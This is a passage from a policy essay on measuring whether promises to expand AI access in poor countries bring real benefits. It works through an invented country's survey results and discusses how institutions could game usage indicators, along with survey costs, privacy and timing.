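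The number of people counted as benefiting can depend on the threshold. The phone advice in Odisha was worth roughly $1.35 to $2.25 a year to each farmer at its lowest cost, so a $1 threshold would count 7 million farmers and a $10 threshold would count none. Recipients should have a say in setting the threshold because they know how much difference $10 makes to them.

In an invented country with 20 million adults, a baseline survey in 2027, before any new services start, finds that 8 per cent have used AI in the past three months and 3 per cent benefit under the rule. The government then draws lots to choose which districts get the promised services first. Those districts contain 10 million adults, and the districts with the other 10 million wait until late 2030. Free chatbots are available everywhere, so the government can use the waiting districts to estimate what would have happened without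 the promised services.

Now suppose the promise had left "benefit" undefined, and the companies chose to count anyone who had used AI. They could pay mobile operators to have an AI assistant answer when people check their phone credit. Callers would hear that they were talking to an AI and could truthfully tell an interviewer that they had used one, but they would only learn their balance, as they did before.

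In early 2030, a survey of the districts that went first finds:

| Measure | Adults, out of 10 million | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Used an AI tool in the past three months | 5.2 million | 52% |
| Use AI weekly for work, study, health or farming | 1.5 million | 15% |
| Regularly use a tool that passed the $10 test | 0.9 million | 9% |
| Receive an AI forecast that passed the $10 test | 1.0 million | 10% |
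| Benefit in at least one of these two ways | 1.8 million | 18% |
| Benefit in the waiting districts | 1.2 million | 12% |
| Difference that the promise made | 0.6 million | 6% |

The companies have kept the promise by their own definition, which counts checking phone credit as use. The measure of regular use excludes this, because it isn't work, study, health or farming, and on that measure the rate falls from 52 to 15 per cent. The companies could then pay teachers to log in every week, which would raise regular use without teaching anyone more. Only the trials would show that the pupils had gained nothing.

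The 18 per cent should also be broken down by wealth. If 1.5 million of the 1.8 million people who benefit are in the better-off half of these districts' population, 30 per cent of that half benefit, compared with 6 per cent of the poorer half. A promise meant for poor people should include a separate threshold for them and a rule for close results, since a survey result of 52 per cent with a margin of error of 3 points isn't enough to establish that the true figure is above 50.

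The calculation still leaves out other people's losses. If a shop's gain comes from a neighbour in the same district, the survey records the gain but not the neighbour's loss. Comparing the consumption of the poorest 40 per cent in the two sets of districts would capture some of these losses, though a budget survey would probably not detect a change as small as $10 a year.

### Objections

Schooling shows how a target can be met without achieving its purpose. Aspen Digital notes that many countries raised enrolment to meet global education goals, yet even before the pandemic most 10-year-olds in poorer countries couldn't understand a simple text, and nearly 70 per cent can't now. Tracking use, regular use and measured gain together helps, because it is harder to raise all three than to raise one without helping anyone. Random audits and secret test questions also help. The incentive to look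 good remains, however, and a government that ties large payments to any single indicator should expect people to manipulate it. Aspen Digital still credits indicators with making objectives clearer and improving comparisons between countries.

Its second criticism is that funders decide what success means. The American aid agency USAID introduced a planning method that turned aims into a grid of indicators. Other donors copied it, and by the 1990s the EU required it in its aid projects. Ten indicators chosen by outsiders would have the same problem. Instead, each country could reserve two of its survey questions for the issues its people rank highest, and farmers or patients could decide before a trial starts how large a gain would be worthwhile. That would give them influence on the results, but funders could still stop paying for the interviews.

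Statistical offices in poor countries have few staff and many requests, and members of ITU's expert group raised concerns about questionnaires that are already long. At 30 seconds a question, asking 2,400 people six questions takes 120 hours of interviewing, which is little for a survey that is already visiting those households. Translation, testing and analysis take more time, and a new question may displace an old one about water or school meals. Donors should pay the full cost, and offices should be free to refuse. Programme records can also burden staff, and nurses shouldn't have to fill in forms to show that AI has saved them time. The World Bank cites research on "counterproductive computing", in which collecting data for an algorithm distracts overstretched officials from their main work.

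Usage data could also help governments watch their citizens. A country's total reveals little about individuals, but a breakdown by district, age, sex and topic might narrow the count to four older women who asked about a particular illness. The statistical unit should therefore receive totals and never conversations, publish nothing for areas smaller than a large region, and exclude politics, religion and sexual health from the topics. Companies already hold the conversations, and a government that wants them will probably ask the companies directly. Publishing totals adds little to that risk, but giving ministries access to the records would add a lot.

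The hardest problem for surveys is how quickly AI changes. Statisticians began planning Eurostat's 2023 household survey in 2021, agreed the questionnaire in February 2022, collected the answers in spring 2023 and published the results that December (Attwenger, 2024, *Measuring how people use AI*). ChatGPT came out in November 2022, after the legal acts for the survey had been published. Questions that describe what a tool does, with a list of examples that interviewers update, would stay useful for longer than questions about specific products.

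Surveys can be run monthly, as the European Central Bank does with about 20,000 people in 11 euro-area countries. Cyprus Mail's *AI saves workers three hours a week, according to the study* (2026) reports from this survey that the share of workers using AI on the job rose from 26 per cent in 2024 to 41 per cent in 2025 and 52 per cent in 2026, and that users reported saving a median of three hours a week. In a low-income country, a monthly survey would have to be done by phone and would miss people who don't have one.

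Statisticians could correct for this by comparing the two kinds of survey. If a phone survey finds that 20 per cent of adults use AI and a face-to-face survey in the same month finds 14 per cent, the ratio is 0.7. If a later phone survey finds 25 per cent, multiplying by 0.7 gives an estimate of 17.5 per cent for all adults. The correction becomes inaccurate if AI spreads at a different speed among people without phones, so interviewers would still have to visit in person every two years.
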